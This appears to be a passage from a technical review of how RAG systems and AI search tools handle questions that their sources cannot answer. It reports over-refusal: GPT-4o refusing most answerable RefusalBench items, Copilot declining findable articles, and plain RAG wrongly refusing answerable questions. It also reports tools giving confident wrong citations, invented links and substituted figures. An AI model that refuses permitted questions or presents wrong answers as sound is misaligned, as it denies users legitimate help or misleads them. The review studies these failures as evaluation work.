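Khoeurn and colleagues separated these mixed replies from clear refusals. They tested systems that answer questions from 245 Korean regional policy reports. Of their 100 questions, 10 had no answer in the reports. They classified a reply as a refusal if it declined without offering a substitute, a hedge if it acknowledged the gap but then supplied other information, and an answer if it did neither.

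Their own system, MARO, uses several steps to plan the search, compare draft answers and write a reply. They compared it with plain RAG, which retrieved the eight most similar passages and called the model once. The plain system's prompt instructed it to say when the retrieved material didn't contain the answer. The table shows the first of three runs. Every system used the same language model, Qwen3-14B. The guard replaces a reply with a refusal when the passages support fewer than half of its claims.

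| System | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: hedged | Unanswerable: answered | Answerable: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| MARO | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| MARO with a guard | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 90 |
| MARO with a guard and a wider search | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 90 |

One unanswerable question was about the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service. Plain RAG declined to answer, while MARO replied that the figure wasn't in the material and then gave the 2019 and 2020 subsidies for ordinary city and rural buses.

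When replies are scored only as refusals or answers, a hedge like MARO's bus reply has to be counted as one or the other. MARO abstained on nine of the ten unanswerable questions in that run if hedges count as abstentions, and on none if they count as answers.

Even the separate category for hedges includes both good and bad replies. A labelled suggestion helps a patient, but the bus reply gives figures for another service and other years, which may lead a policy researcher to use the wrong number. Khoeurn and colleagues' keyword rule also required a refusal to be shorter than 400 characters, so a short reply with a helpful suggestion could count as a refusal and a longer version as a hedge.

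Still, the rule agreed with human reviewers about refusals in 67 of 80 cases, compared with 45 for the language model that judged the answers.

For about half of the wrongly refused questions, plain RAG had retrieved at least one of the passages needed for the answer. The researchers attribute these refusals to the strict prompt and the rest to the search.

MARO's guard relies on a faithfulness score, so a silent substitution could pass it.

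### AI search engines that named the wrong article

Deployed products have similarly tended to answer rather than decline. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The researchers took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

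People checked all 1,600 replies, and more than 60% were wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, 94%. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies, and never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. Its refusals weren't necessarily a sign of good judgement, because none of the publishers had blocked its web crawler and it should have been able to find the articles.

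The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than the free versions they were compared with, but also gave more wrong answers. The Tow Center attributes this mainly to their tendency to give a definite answer instead of declining. Counting only correct answers would have favored the paid tools.

Some of the wrong articles may have been forced matches, where a tool couldn't reach the article an excerpt came from and returned a similar one. However, the testers couldn't see what each search had returned, and the tools also made up links. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, which can happen even when the search hasn't found a wrong document.

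The excerpts were real, so the right response was usually to find the article, not to say that it didn't exist. The testers also ran each query only once, on products that are now almost two years old. The results don't give a current rate for any product, but they show that live search alone didn't make these tools decline when they were wrong.

### Why refusal needs a second number

A refusal rate on its own favours systems that refuse too much. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those answerable questions contained slight flaws that a careful reader could resolve, so GPT-4o would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary questions. Across the models tested, those that missed fewer refusals generally made more unnecessary ones (a correlation of −0.78).

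The choice of prompt can change both numbers a great deal. UAEval4RAG's tests compared three prompts on the same two corpora.

| Corpus and prompt | Answerable questions correct (%) | Unanswerable requests, acceptable replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, default | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA, second prompt | 88.4 | 84.3 |
| TriviaQA, third prompt | 74.8 | 83.0 |
| MuSiQue, default | 49.0 | 61.7 |
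| MuSiQue, second prompt | 44.0 | 85.8 |
| MuSiQue, third prompt | 16.0 | 88.0 |

On MuSiQue, the third prompt handled unanswerable requests best, but the system answered only 16% of the answerable questions correctly. On TriviaQA, the second prompt greatly improved the handling of unanswerable requests without reducing correct answers, so the trade-off, though common, is not inevitable.

The framework also combines the two results into a joint score:

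$$s=0.7\times\text{correctness}+0.3\times\text{acceptable ratio}$$

With these weights, the default prompt scores about 52.8 on MuSiQue and the third prompt 37.6. Swapping the weights would give the default about 57.9 and the third prompt 66.4, reversing the ranking without any change in the replies. The framework's designers say users should choose weights for their own application, which is reasonable, but readers still need both original numbers.

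Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 50 of them unanswerable, and the rates from the first run in the Korean results apply. Plain RAG would refuse all 50 unanswerable questions but wrongly refuse 190 answerable ones. MARO with a guard and a wider search would wrongly refuse about 74 answerable questions and hedge on 10 of the unanswerable ones. Plain RAG would therefore avoid 10 hedges but wrongly refuse about 116 more questions.

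These projections are rough because each system was tested on only ten unanswerable questions. Even plain RAG's perfect result has a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%. But a hospital could make the same calculation with its own results and decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

The mix of questions can also change whether one system seems better than another. Khoeurn and colleagues had a language model score correctness from 0 to 2. Over three runs, MARO led plain RAG by 0.141 points on the answerable questions. Including the ten unanswerable questions reduced the lead to 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200.

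### The question type these benchmarks leave out

A model can have different reasons to decline a question, and how the retrieved text can help depends on the reason. The table applies the main types of reason to the hospital's system.

| Type of question | Example | What the retrieved text offers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer missing | "How do surgeons treat carotid stenosis?", when the leaflet only defines it | The right subject without the necessary detail | RGB, NoMIRACL, RefusalBench, EnterpriseRAG and the Korean study |
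| False premise | "Which bone does carotid stenosis narrow?" | Often a fact that contradicts the question | UAEval4RAG, AbstentionBench and RefusalBench |
| Outside the corpus | "How do I care for a broken wrist?", when no leaflet covers it | Passages about other subjects | UAEval4RAG |
| Invented concept with a close real neighbour | "What is urodynamic carotid stenosis?" | An accurate account of the neighbour, with nothing to show that the concept is invented | PhantomBench, without a search |

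The types overlap, since a question about an invented disease has a false premise and its answer is missing from the corpus.

None of these benchmarks uses a live search to test invented concepts that closely resemble real ones and also scores whether a system treats the two as equivalent. Muhamed and colleagues compare their benchmark with 19 others and don't describe any of them as doing this. ELOQ probably comes closest, with questions for which a retrieved document seems relevant but doesn't contain the answer. A newer or less well-known benchmark may do all of this.

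Related text doesn't reliably make a model decline. Even the best model in *EnterpriseRAG* declined in less than half of the knowledge-gap cases. A closer match may make declining harder. In *UAEval4RAG*'s tests, replies to harmful requests were acceptable 38% of the time on MuSiQue, where the search found an average of 4.0 related passages per question, and at least 60% of the time on two corpora where it found about 2.5. Harmful requests are a different problem from invented concepts, and four corpora are a small sample, but the researchers also think the extra supporting detail misled the system.

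These results can't be used to estimate how often a system would explain the invented term "urodynamic carotid stenosis". GPT-4o gave unacceptable replies to about a fifth of UAEval4RAG's false-premise requests, while the models in *EnterpriseRAG* failed to decline in 57–93% of cases. A question about an invented term could be harder to decline than one with a false premise, because the text doesn't contradict the term. It could also be easier to decline than a question whose answer is simply missing, because the model may detect that the name is unfamiliar and there is no real answer to recall.

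The share of failures that would be false equivalences is even less certain. A strict refusal score has an advantage over a faithfulness score here because it would fail any answer that isn't a refusal, including "Carotid stenosis is a narrowing of an artery in the neck." But an answer describing a made-up disease with its own symptoms would also fail, so the hospital couldn't tell from the score whether to work on the match between names or on the model's tendency to invent.

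Adding questions about invented terms to UAEval4RAG could fill much of this gap, since it already works with any corpus and runs the system's real search. The judge would receive both the invented term and the real one, and sort each reply using the scoring sheet described earlier. Questions using real synonyms would serve as controls.
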